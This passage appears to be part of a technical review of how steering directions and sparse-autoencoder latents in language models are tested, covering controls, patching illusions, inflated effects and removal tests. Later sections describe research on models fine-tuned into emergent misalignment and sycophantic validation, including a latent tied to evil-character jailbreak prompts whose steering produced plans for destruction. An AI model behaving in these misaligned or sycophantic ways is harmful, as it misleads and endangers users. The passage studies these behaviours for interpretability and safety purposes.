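The p-value before adjustment is one plus the number of controls that match or beat the candidate, divided by one plus the number of controls. If none of the 320 controls matches or beats the candidate, the p-value is 1/321, or about 0.003, and correcting for three comparisons raises it to 0.009. The candidate met the researchers' preset threshold of 0.01 against the random and main-subspace controls but not against the scrambled ones.

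With only 100 controls per family, the smallest possible adjusted p-value would have been 3/101, or about 0.030, so even a direction that beat every control would have failed the test.

The candidate also had to pass a tail test, because steering can backfire on some prompts even when its average effect is in the intended direction. Luo and colleagues took the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, which is close to the fifth percentile, and compared it with the same figure for each control. The candidate's value was −1.50, so at least seven questions moved 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. The candidate failed the test against all three families of controls, with adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97. They had not measured how often a good direction would pass, so they treat the result as a failure to establish the effect, not as evidence against it.

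The negative gave a clearer result. It changed the score by −3.90, which makes the directional part 4.07 and the shared part only 0.17.

The random controls raised the score by 1.12 on average. A random draw is as likely to produce −v as v, so effects that depend on the sign should cancel. The 1.12 must therefore come from the part of the effect that v and −v share, which means that disturbing this model tended to raise the score whatever the direction. Subtracting 1.12 from the candidate's 4.23 would be wrong, because the candidate's own shared part was much smaller.

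### Why scrambled directions stay aligned

A quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the candidate, even though reversing half the pairs at random should destroy the link with the behaviour. The share was 8 per cent for directions in the main subspace and zero for random directions. All four scrambled directions that beat the candidate were nearly copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

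To see why, suppose there are 100 pairs, and each pair's difference has a part of length 3 along the mean difference and a part of length 4 in a direction of its own. Averaging keeps the shared part at 3 and shrinks the separate parts to about 4/√100 = 0.4. Scrambling gives the shared parts random signs, so they shrink too, to about 3/√100 = 0.3. The resulting vector is short, but with about 0.3 along the mean difference and 0.4 elsewhere, its cosine with the mean difference is typically about 0.6 in size. Scaling it up to the required KL divergence undoes the shrinkage. More pairs don't help, because both parts shrink at the same rate, to about 0.03 and 0.04 with 10,000 pairs.

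Luo and colleagues give the general formula. If pᵢ is the projection of pair i's difference dᵢ on the mean difference (scaled to length one), the cosine of a scrambled direction with the candidate has a standard deviation of about

A = √(average of pᵢ²) / √(average of ‖dᵢ‖²)

In the example, A is 3/5. For the sycophancy direction, A was 0.61, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.58. Across 21 sets of activations from two Qwen models, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

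A is closely related to Braun's directional agreement, which creates a trade-off. More consistent pairs tend to give a direction that steers better, but they also make the scrambled controls more similar to it. If every pair had exactly the same difference, about half the scrambled directions would point the same way as the candidate, and no candidate could pass. Reversing exactly half the pairs would prevent this, because the part of the difference that all pairs share would cancel. Luo and colleagues used a balanced scheme like this in later experiments, reversing eight pairs in every 16. With either scheme, the cosines between the controls and the candidate are easy to compute and report with the p-value.

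A failure against scrambled controls therefore shows that the result can't single out one direction, though the candidate may still be better than an unrelated one. When Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 controls by their cosine with the candidate, the average effect was 1.23 near zero, 3.07 at 0.30 (73 per cent of the candidate's effect) and 4.13 at 0.90. These averages mix three kinds of control, so they don't isolate the effect of cosine similarity, but the steep rise followed by a plateau suggests that many directions would steer this model almost as well as the candidate.

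### Can a good direction pass?

A negative result means little if the test is impossible to pass, so Luo and colleagues also ran the full test on two other behaviours: continuing an English text in French, which should be easy to steer, and avoiding toxic language. They used 512 test examples and 999 controls per family.

| Model and behaviour | Average effect | Tail effect | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
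| Qwen3-14B, French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, French | 1.23 | 0.53 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, less toxic | 2.65 | 0.61 | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B, less toxic | 1.12 | −0.29 | Fail |

A direction can pass the tests, including the tail test, but none of the three passes held up when the assumption behind the scrambled controls was slightly relaxed.

The researchers also built artificial directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score. At the usual KL divergence, raising the cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, increased the effect only 2.5 times, from 1.70 to 4.27. A smaller test used 100 controls per family and required a direction to beat the 95th percentile of each family. Artificial directions with a cosine of 0.15, the same as the sycophancy direction's, failed this test and those at 0.20 passed, so a test like this can easily miss a direction with a substantial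 effect.

### Does the effect transfer?

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with new pairs and 1,024 test claims from a fact-checking dataset. In Qwen3-14B, the average score rose by 0.37 with the direction and fell by 0.90 with its negative, but accuracy did not improve reliably. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, neither measure passed. In Gemma-3-27B, the direction lowered the score by 0.13 when it should have raised it.

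To test what such a direction does, the researchers wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They ran the prompts on Qwen and DeepSeek and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three of them it lowered that score when the user was right. In those three cases, steering seems to have made the model contradict the user whether or not the user was right. The wording of the pairs may have contributed, since in the examples used to build the directions, the desired answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes".

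Human raters found that steering DeepSeek raised the share of free-text replies with the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without lowering it when the user was right. Qwen's answer scores had transferred best, but its rise in free text was under 2 points and could have been chance. A test of flattery needs prompts where the user is right as well as prompts where the user is wrong.

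### When an average of zero is uninformative

In each of the 109 settings, Raj compared the candidate with three kinds of control, using 20 of each kind. The first column of figures gives the average gain from the controls, and the second gives the share of settings in which the candidate's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls' gains.

| Controls | Average gain | Candidate above the 97.5th percentile |
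|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Scrambled pairs, equal length | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, equal KL divergence | 0.003 | 84% |

The candidates' average gain of 0.124 is far larger than the controls' averages, which are close to zero, but this doesn't show that a candidate is more powerful than an individual control. The effects of random and scrambled directions would average close to zero even if each effect were large. If half the controls raised the probability by 0.12 and half lowered it by 0.12, their average effect would be zero, although each control would be about as powerful as a candidate.

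Symmetry cancels only the part of an effect that depends on direction, which is why the random controls in *SteerCheck* still averaged 1.12. Raj's averages also combine settings that steer towards a behaviour with settings that steer away from it. If disturbance alone makes a model more sycophantic, that increase counts as a positive gain when steering towards sycophancy and a negative gain when steering away from it, so it largely cancels as well.

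The comparison with the 97.5th percentile is therefore the informative one. With 20 controls, that percentile lies between the largest and second-largest effects. A candidate drawn from the same distribution as the controls would exceed it 5 to 10 per cent of the time. The candidates exceeded it in 72 to 96 per cent of settings, which is strong evidence that they usually do better than the controls but much weaker evidence about any single setting. The 109 settings are also not independent, because they share models and behaviours. The candidates had a small advantage too, because Raj chose each layer to suit the candidate and used the same layer for its controls.

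Scrambled pairs were again the hardest controls to beat, probably in part because their directions align with the candidate. In Llama 3.1, the candidate beat them in only 53 per cent of settings. Controls with equal KL divergence were harder to beat than those of equal length, which would make sense if some random directions must be scaled up more to change the output as much. In Mistral, only 82 per cent of the equal-divergence controls could be matched to the required divergence, compared with more than 99 per cent in the other models.

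### The trade-off between behaviour and ability

Strong steering may change the behaviour but also make the model worse at other tasks. Raj measured this with three multiple-choice benchmarks covering academic knowledge, science and common sense. Raj accepted a steering strength if, on every benchmark, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy was no more than a fixed limit below zero. Raj tried limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points for each combination of model, behaviour and steering sign, then checked the chosen strengths on new questions.

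| Limit on lost accuracy | Combinations with an acceptable push | Passed for behaviour on new data | Passed for both behaviour and ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | Not given | 43 |

With the strictest limit, the behaviour nearly always changed as intended, but most settings failed the ability check. Some of these failures may be due to sampling error. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5 per cent of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy stays the same, but the standard error of the change is 0.58 percentage points, so the confidence interval reaches down to −1.1 points and the setting fails. Testing against a limit of 1 point would therefore need more than 1,500 questions.

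The limits also protected only the abilities that Raj measured. Steering at the 3-point limit lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by an average of 10.2 percentage points, and multiple-choice benchmarks had not shown a loss this large. However, the mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6 per cent. It rose more when the push was larger relative to the usual size of the activations.

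Free text revealed further problems. A model judge scored replies from 0 to 4 for three behaviours under the same settings.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal did not increase it. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both made the models hallucinate more, so the directional part of the effect was about zero. Raj did not check the judge against human ratings. The scores also make steering look safer than it was, because they exclude 12 of the 288 sets of replies for containing a steered Llama 3.1 reply that never ended.

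Steering's effects on unrelated behaviours also need to be measured directly. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours at seven depths in every model and measured the effect on the other six, making 1,176 measurements in all. The cosine between two behaviours' directions had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of steering one on the other. The correlation fell to 0.04 when absolute values were used, so the size of a cosine barely predicted the size of a side effect.

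## How an intervention test can mislead

A direction can outperform every control and still play no part in how the model normally produces the behaviour. Interventions put a model into states that ordinary text may never produce, and in those states the output can depend on paths that are usually inactive. An intervention test can also miss a direction that the model does use, because removing it may hardly change the output.

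### Full effect, no role

Much of the evidence comes from patching along a single direction. The researcher takes the activation a from one run and a′ from another, and replaces only the projection on v:

patched activation = a + ((a′ − a) · v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network small enough to check by hand to show what can go wrong. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden units (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The value reaches the output through h₃. Unit h₁ also holds x, but the output doesn't depend on it, so its direction is disconnected. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is zero for every input, so its direction is dormant.

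The table shows what happens when we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ only, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ only, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ only, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect, but patching along their diagonal has the full effect. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the projection of this difference on the diagonal is 2.83, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The difference in h₁ determines how much the patch changes h₂, and the change in h₂ affects the output.

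Other tests give the same wrong answer. Projecting the diagonal out of (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the direction looks necessary as well as sufficient. The direction's attribution is the slope (1.41) times the change (2.83), which is 4, again the full effect. The gradient estimate is exact here because the network is linear.

The result depends on h₁ and h₃ always being equal. On an input that gave (0, 0, 1), projecting out the diagonal would change nothing, because h₃ would still hold the value. Removing a direction may therefore work on the test prompts but fail on prompts where h₁ and h₃ differ.

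### The same pattern in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small when it completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names is repeated, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The layer 8 MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token position separately, lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

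The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction in the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations. DAS trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it makes the model answer as if the names were in the other order.

| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
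| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0% |
| All of the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The logit difference is normally about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. A fall of 46.7 per cent lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, and a fall of 100 per cent would leave the model with no preference between the names. Yet replacing all the hidden activations, including their projection on this direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

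The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations are disconnected. The learned direction had a disconnected part of length 0.65 and a connected part of length 0.75. The toy network would lead us to expect nearly equal parts. A patch along a direction at angle α from the disconnected direction picks up the difference between the runs in proportion to cos α and passes it to the output in proportion to sin α. The patch's effect is proportional to the product of the two, which is largest at 45 degrees, where the disconnected and connected parts are equal.

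Held-out testing did not expose the problem, even though the test used new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The effect was larger than the original one. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the effect seems to depend on the MLP's position between the two groups of heads.

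The problem also affects edits to a model's knowledge. The ROME method overwrites a fact by making a small change to the weights of one MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues approximated such edits in GPT-2 XL by interventions along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, the interventions' success scores fell below 0.001 out of a maximum of 1. This may explain why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't store it.

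### Checks for a dormant path

Makelov and colleagues propose splitting the direction into its connected and disconnected parts and patching along only the connected part. If most of the effect disappears, the direction probably relies on a dormant path. They also compare how much ordinary examples vary along each part, because a dormant part should vary little. Finally, they patch the whole component to see whether it normally affects the answer.

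They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything computed so far at that token has to pass through it. The residual stream after layer 8 has no direction that all later components ignore. For the last three rows of the table, they therefore counted a direction as connected if it affected the queries of three of the later name-selecting heads. The learned direction kept most of its effect in this test. Its cosine with the gradient of the difference in those heads' attention to the two names was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

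Most behaviour directions come from the residual stream, so they are less prone to this error than directions inside an MLP. The proxy is weaker evidence than the MLP test, because other heads read the residual stream too.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later components, so even a direction that correctly describes the computation will often have a disconnected part.

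They apply the split test to h₃ in the toy network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), because adding the remainder, (0, −0.4, 0.8), doesn't change 2h₂ + h₃. Patching with the connected part at that length raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the full effect, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

This counterexample works only if the connected part keeps its reduced length. Scaling it to length one, as the original code does, gives the direction (0, 0.89, 0.45). Patching along that direction gives hidden units of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which restores the whole effect, although Wu and colleagues write that scaling would make the loss even larger. Scaling also restores the whole effect for the misleading diagonal, because its connected part points the same way. A network with one output has only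 one connected direction, so both candidates pass the scaled test and it can't distinguish them. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 connected dimensions, and the test did separate the two cases there.

The reply's broader point still holds. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes of the toy network's hidden layer gives the diagonal the role that h₃ had. Whether the diagonal counts as genuine therefore depends on whether one treats the three units as the network's real parts. Makelov and colleagues defend the equivalent assumption for language models because attention heads and MLPs have been found to have different functions.

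Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching switched at most 4.2 per cent of answers, although the model gets 91.6 per cent of the prompts right. Their own studies often reach much higher rates, such as about 85 per cent in one model. They conclude that the search failed to find any relevant structure. The original paper replies that four heads write the name signal and three heads read it, so one component can matter without changing the top answer by itself. That is a fair defence of using the logit difference, but it doesn't show that this MLP normally matters.

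Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The conference version keeps the term "illusion" and adds that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

Both sides accept that patching can make a direction affect the output through such geometry, and expect the geometry to be common. They disagree about whether this reveals something about the network. On these prompts, the −8 per cent result is good evidence that the MLP as a whole doesn't pass the order of the names to the output, but two parts of the MLP could still use the signal and cancel each other out. The random-weights experiment makes this less likely, because the same kind of direction appeared where there was no learned computation to cancel. Whether the model normally uses the patched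 path may not matter to someone who only wants to change the output, but it matters to someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because blocking an unused path may leave the normal one intact.

### How training inflates an effect

In the residual stream, the learned direction changed the answer more than replacing the entire activation did, at 140.7 against 123.6 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can exceed the whole. If δ is the difference between the two activations and g is the gradient, the first-order rule gives

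effect of patching along d ≈ (g · d)(δ · d)

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to g · δ, the first-order effect of replacing the whole activation. One direction's effect can therefore be larger than this total only if the other directions together move the score the opposite way.

Suppose δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Replacing the whole activation changes the score by 1. Patching along (0.92, 0.38), which lies halfway between δ and g, changes it by 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. The first patch has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation because it moves the second entry by 0.35, although that entry is the same in both runs.

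If θ is the angle between δ and g, and is less than 90 degrees, the best single direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The factor is 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees, replacing the whole activation has no first-order effect, but patching along the halfway direction does. In the toy network, the angle is 72 degrees and the factor is 2.08, so patching along the halfway direction would raise the output from 1 to 9.3, even though the network's output on x = 5 is only 5.

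Training finds such directions when its objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. DAS usually minimises −log p(desired answer), which keeps falling as the answer becomes more likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models of up to 32 billion parameters, starting at the last activation before the output. Replacing that whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS produced a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of replacing the whole activation.

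They then changed only the objective, penalising the squared distance from the effect of replacing the whole input. Training from the same starting directions now ended a median of 3 per cent away from that effect, so the excess comes mostly from the objective. The excess can also persist on new examples. On new templates for the name task, DAS still exceeded the effect of replacing the whole input in all 13 models where the comparison was possible.

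In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 combinations, DAS had an effect even though replacing the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of those DAS effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the input.

The mean difference was much less affected. Outside the name task, patching along it had effects close to those of patching the whole activation (a slope of 0.88 across locations). If every pair differs along one line, patching along the mean difference transfers the whole difference, so no remaining difference can counteract the patch. This applies to patching, but steering with several times the mean difference can still move the activation further than any natural change would.

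### Comparing with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting three things beside a learned effect:

- The effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place, with its confidence interval. Inside the network, they also try replacing it together with one other region of the sentence, in case the two work jointly, and use whichever gives the larger effect on the training pairs.
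- The ratio of the learned effect to that reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, the excess shouldn't count as stronger evidence. If the reference is not clearly above zero, the learned effect isn't evidence that the model uses that place.
- The learned effect with later attention weights held at their values from the unpatched run.

Each example pair needs at most five patched forward passes. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Each result is a multiple of the effect of switching to a negative review.

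| Place | Learned direction | Whole activation | Learned, attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | at most 0.0004 | 0.006 |
| Last activation before the output | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 |

Patching the learned direction at "cherished" had more than eight times the effect of patching the whole activation. Most of this disappeared when attention was held fixed, because the direction had made the end of the sentence attend more to the patched word. No attention is computed after the last activation, so the excess there must come from the angle between δ and g.

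The comparison measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction is the right one. The toy network's diagonal is the wrong direction, but it passes because it has the same effect as replacing all three hidden units, a ratio of 1. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, yet it passed several other tests. A high ratio means that the effect's size is inflated, but the direction may still be useful.

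The reference can also be too low. It will miss an effect that needs three or more regions of the sentence at once. It will also miss an effect carried by a region's earlier tokens, because the patch covers only the last token. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only patching, in models without instruction tuning, so the amount of inflation when steering or projecting out a direction in a chat model is unknown.

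### When removal shows too little

Removing a direction can also understate its role. Other directions or tokens may carry the same information, or later components may make up for the loss.

In the movie review, both "sweet" and "cherished" reveal the reviewer's opinion. At layer 2, replacing the activation at either word with one from a negative review moved the answer only about half as far as replacing the whole layer, because the other word still expressed the original opinion. The same problem can arise when a researcher removes a direction instead of replacing activations, for example by projecting out a flattery direction at one token but leaving it at another.

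In the refusal experiment by Wang, Miehling and colleagues, projecting out the directions for general refusal didn't reliably stop Llama-3.1-8B from refusing, although steering with them worked. Other directions may have carried the same information, or later layers may have restored what was removed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

McGrath and colleagues (2023), whom Makelov and colleagues cite on compensation, found components in large language models that are normally inactive but take over when another component is removed. GPT-2 small has similar backup heads for the name task. A removal test then measures the model's behaviour after other components have compensated for the missing one.

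If a direction normally contributes 2.0 to the behaviour score, but removing it makes a backup head contribute 1.7, the score falls by only 0.3. Repeating the removal while holding that head's output at its normal value would show the full fall of 2.0. The test should hold only the suspected backup fixed, because holding every later component fixed would also block the paths through which the direction normally acts.

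When two directions carry the same information, measuring their effect requires removing both together. If removing them separately lowers the score by 0.3 and 0.2, but removing both lowers it by 2.5, each direction compensated when the other was removed. The same test on random pairs of directions is a necessary control, because removing more of an activation also causes more general damage.

Projecting the mean difference m out of both groups makes their mean difference at that layer exactly zero on the examples used to compute m, even if a classifier could still separate the groups. Computing the mean difference there again therefore won't reveal what is left. Computing it at a later layer is more informative. If it is large, the edit missed other directions or tokens that carry the behaviour.

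The result of an intervention test also depends on how the effect is scored. In GPT-2, replacing the whole residual stream more than cancelled the average preference for the right name but switched only 54.8 per cent of answers. A researcher who counted only changed answers could miss a substantial effect, particularly when removing one of several components that contribute to the behaviour.

### What each outcome allows one to conclude

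The table assumes that the effects already exceed those of matched controls.

| Outcome | Conclusion it permits | Test that would separate the remaining explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Patching along v changes the score, but replacing the whole activation doesn't | v can change the behaviour from this place. There is no evidence that the model normally does so. | Patch along the connected part alone, and repeat with attention held fixed. |
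| Both change the score by a similar amount | Information at this place affects the behaviour. v may still combine a disconnected and a dormant direction. | Find which earlier components write to v and which later ones read it, and use prompts that break the usual correlations. |
| Patching along v changes the score more than replacing the whole activation | The place matters if the whole activation has a clear effect, but the size of v's effect is inflated. | Compare v with the mean difference, or retrain it to match the whole activation's effect. |
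| Adding v changes the score, but projecting it out doesn't | v can produce the behaviour. The model may not need it, or something may replace it. | Project v out at every layer, remove it together with other candidates, and hold suspected backups fixed. |
| Projecting v out changes the score, but adding it doesn't | The behaviour depended on v on these prompts, or the removal caused damage. v may need another feature to be present. | Set the projection to its average instead of zero, and add v on prompts where the other feature is active. |
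| Neither adding v nor projecting it out changes the score | There is no evidence that v matters at this place and strength. | Replace the whole activation. If the score moves, look for another direction there. |

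## Using the two methods together on one behaviour

When the candidates are SAE latents, activation differences and attribution can each supply a shortlist. Running the same steering test on both lists shows how many latents on each change the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing made this comparison in December 2025 on the model trained on inaccurate health information and on a second model with a different fault.

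### Two shortlists for one steering test

The first model studied showed emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice about one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. OpenAI measures this with a misalignment score, which is the percentage of the model's answers to a set of open-ended questions that a judge model rates as misaligned. The second model studied sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

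The activation-difference pipeline needs two closely related models, one that misbehaves and one that doesn't:

1. Run both models on the same prompts and record each latent's average activation.
2. Rank the latents by the difference between the two models.
3. Steer with each of the top latents and grade the replies.

The attribution pipeline replaces the first two steps and needs only the misbehaving model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose prompts that this model sometimes answered badly and sometimes well, and sampled both kinds of reply. This gave 35 pairs of replies for misalignment and 148 for undesirable validation. They then ranked the latents by the difference in attribution between the two replies in each pair, averaged over prompt tokens and pairs.

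The two replies in each of these pairs have the same activations at the prompt tokens, so an activation difference between them can't rank latents there. The contrast has to come from another source, such as a second model.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the top 100 latents from each ranking in two ways. They steered the misbehaving model away from each latent's direction to see whether its behaviour improved, and steered a separate, well-behaved model towards that direction to see whether its behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the replies.

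Attribution did better in the second case study too. More of the latents it selected changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. Many of the latents on the misalignment list were also obviously related to misalignment. When the researchers compared the latents' directions with the vectors that the model uses to score output tokens, the closest tokens included "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

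### The provocative latent

The same latent came first in both attribution rankings. It also had the largest effect of any latent on either list when the researchers steered the well-behaved model towards bad behaviour, raising misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. These are probably percentage points, since misalignment was at zero before steering.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. In ordinary web text, it is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments. The tokens closest to its direction include "unacceptable", "screaming" and "revolt". Steering with it produces aggressive text, often with violent rhetoric.

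Two unrelated rankings of two million latents would almost never agree on first place by chance, but the shared latent may represent extreme language rather than a common cause of misconduct. A reply that urges a user to do something harmful and a reply that wildly endorses a user's theory are both over the top, so a latent for extreme language could make either more likely. It could also raise the misalignment score through tone alone if the judge marks violent rhetoric as misaligned regardless of the advice. Grading tone separately from content would help distinguish the two explanations.

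The largest of many measured effects tends to be a slight overestimate. If 200 latents all had the same true effect and each measurement had a standard error of 3 points, the highest result would be about 8 points too high on average. This bias is too small to explain an effect of 53 points, but measuring the latent's effect again on new prompts would give a more accurate estimate.

### How much the comparison shows

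The two rankings used different data, so part of attribution's advantage could come from better examples. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when a model learns many things at once, but they didn't test this.

The only control in the charts is the typical range of effects from steering with random latents. This shows that many of the listed latents do something unusual, but not that they are specific to misalignment. Showing that would take stronger controls, such as latents for other vivid writing styles, matched for side effects. The researchers were also testing their own method, and a model was the only grader.

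A companion post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, better illustrates what a ranking by activation difference can miss. It examines the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice. Dupre la Tour added each latent back at every token, at 0.4 times the median length of the residual-stream activations, to see whether the misaligned models recovered.

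The latent whose activation had fallen most was also the most effective. It is strongly active at the start of every assistant reply, and restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. But the ten most effective latents ranked 1, 66, 75, 135, 249, 278, 348, 505, 860 and 950 by fall in activation, so a shortlist of the top 100 would have included only three of them.

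Many of these latents could restore good behaviour, but suppressing them in the original model did little to cause bad behaviour. Latents for misaligned personas, which had become more active after fine-tuning, could do both. Searching only for latents that became more active, or testing only whether steering causes misalignment, would therefore miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

A fairer comparison would run both rankings on the same two models and the same text. For each latent direction d, one ranking would use the difference in projection between the models, and the other would multiply that difference by the slope:

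combined score = (g · d) × ((a_tuned − a_original) · d)

This is ordinary attribution with the original model's activation as the baseline. The two rankings would use the same data, so any difference in their steering results would come from the gradient.

### Has anyone repeated it?

No other group seems to have published a replication of this comparison on emergent misalignment. The closest follow-up work repeats only the activation-difference half. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice, then averaged the activations of the original and fine-tuned models at the last token before the reply. They subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's and ranked 131,072 SAE latents by the cosine between each latent's direction and this difference.

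They steered with the top 200 latents on 32 two-choice questions and read the texts that most activated each latent. One latent in Llama responded to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play an evil character, and steering with it produced plans for widespread destruction. Qwen had latents for cruelty, fictional villains and sarcasm. Removing ten hand-picked latents from a single layer substantially reduced the rate of misaligned replies and left the text coherent, although some misalignment remained. A comparison with removing ten random latents would have made this a stronger test.

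The same ten latents in each model also tended to become more active after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though by less, so some of the increase comes from fine-tuning in general. The main results came from one fine-tuning run per model, but a quick check with three random seeds gave fairly similar sets of latents.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) also starts from activation differences, measured on 44 prompts, and then narrows the list to latents with a causal role. Both projects add evidence that a few latents have a large influence on emergent misalignment, but neither shows whether attribution would have found better ones.

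Two other studies compare attribution with activation-based methods, but on different problems. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), latents located by gradient attribution usually had a much larger steering effect than latents located by correlation, at similar strengths. The study measured this effect as the change in a probe's log-odds, and the researchers suggest that attribution probably did better because it had selected latents for their influence on that same probe.

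Guo and colleagues' removal tests on short answers come closest to an independent check. They compared sets of latents chosen by attribution with sets chosen by a statistical ranking that used only activations and outputs. Attribution's sets had the larger average effect in three of the four models, by 0.21 to 1.38 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability. In the fourth, Gemma-2-2B, the statistical ranking's sets had the larger effect, by 0.21 standard deviations. Attribution is therefore a good first choice for a shortlist, but adding the top latents from an activation ranking takes little extra work and may catch some that attribution misses.

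### Tracing a steering vector with gradients

The two methods can also work in sequence. A contrast supplies a steering vector, and gradients then show which later components turn the added vector into a change in the output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) introduces a method for this called steering attribution.

The researchers added vectors for concepts such as bread to the residual stream of Gemma-3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered "Yes" in about 39 per cent of runs with an injection at layer 37 and in none of the runs without one. The researchers wanted to know how the model's later layers produced the "Yes".

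Let c be the steering strength, z a latent's activation, and M the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". The latent's contribution is the product of two slopes:

contribution = (change in z per unit of c) × (change in M per unit of z)

The figures here are invented.

| Latent | Change in z per unit of strength | Slope of M | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Default "No" | −2.0 | −0.5 | 1.00 |
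| Agreement | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.00 |

The food latent responds most to the injected vector but hardly affects the answer. The answer is most sensitive to the agreement latent, but the vector doesn't activate it. The default "No" latent matters most because the injection suppresses it, which makes the model more likely to answer "Yes".

Forward-mode differentiation gives the first slope for every latent by carrying the derivative with respect to c through the network alongside the activations. An ordinary backward pass gives the second. Together, the two passes take about as much computation as four forward passes, however many latents there are. Unlike attributions based on projections, the contributions add up exactly to the slope of M with respect to c, provided they include every latent at one layer, at every token, and the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The slopes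 change as the push gets stronger, so the researchers integrate their product from zero up to the chosen strength, as in integrated gradients.

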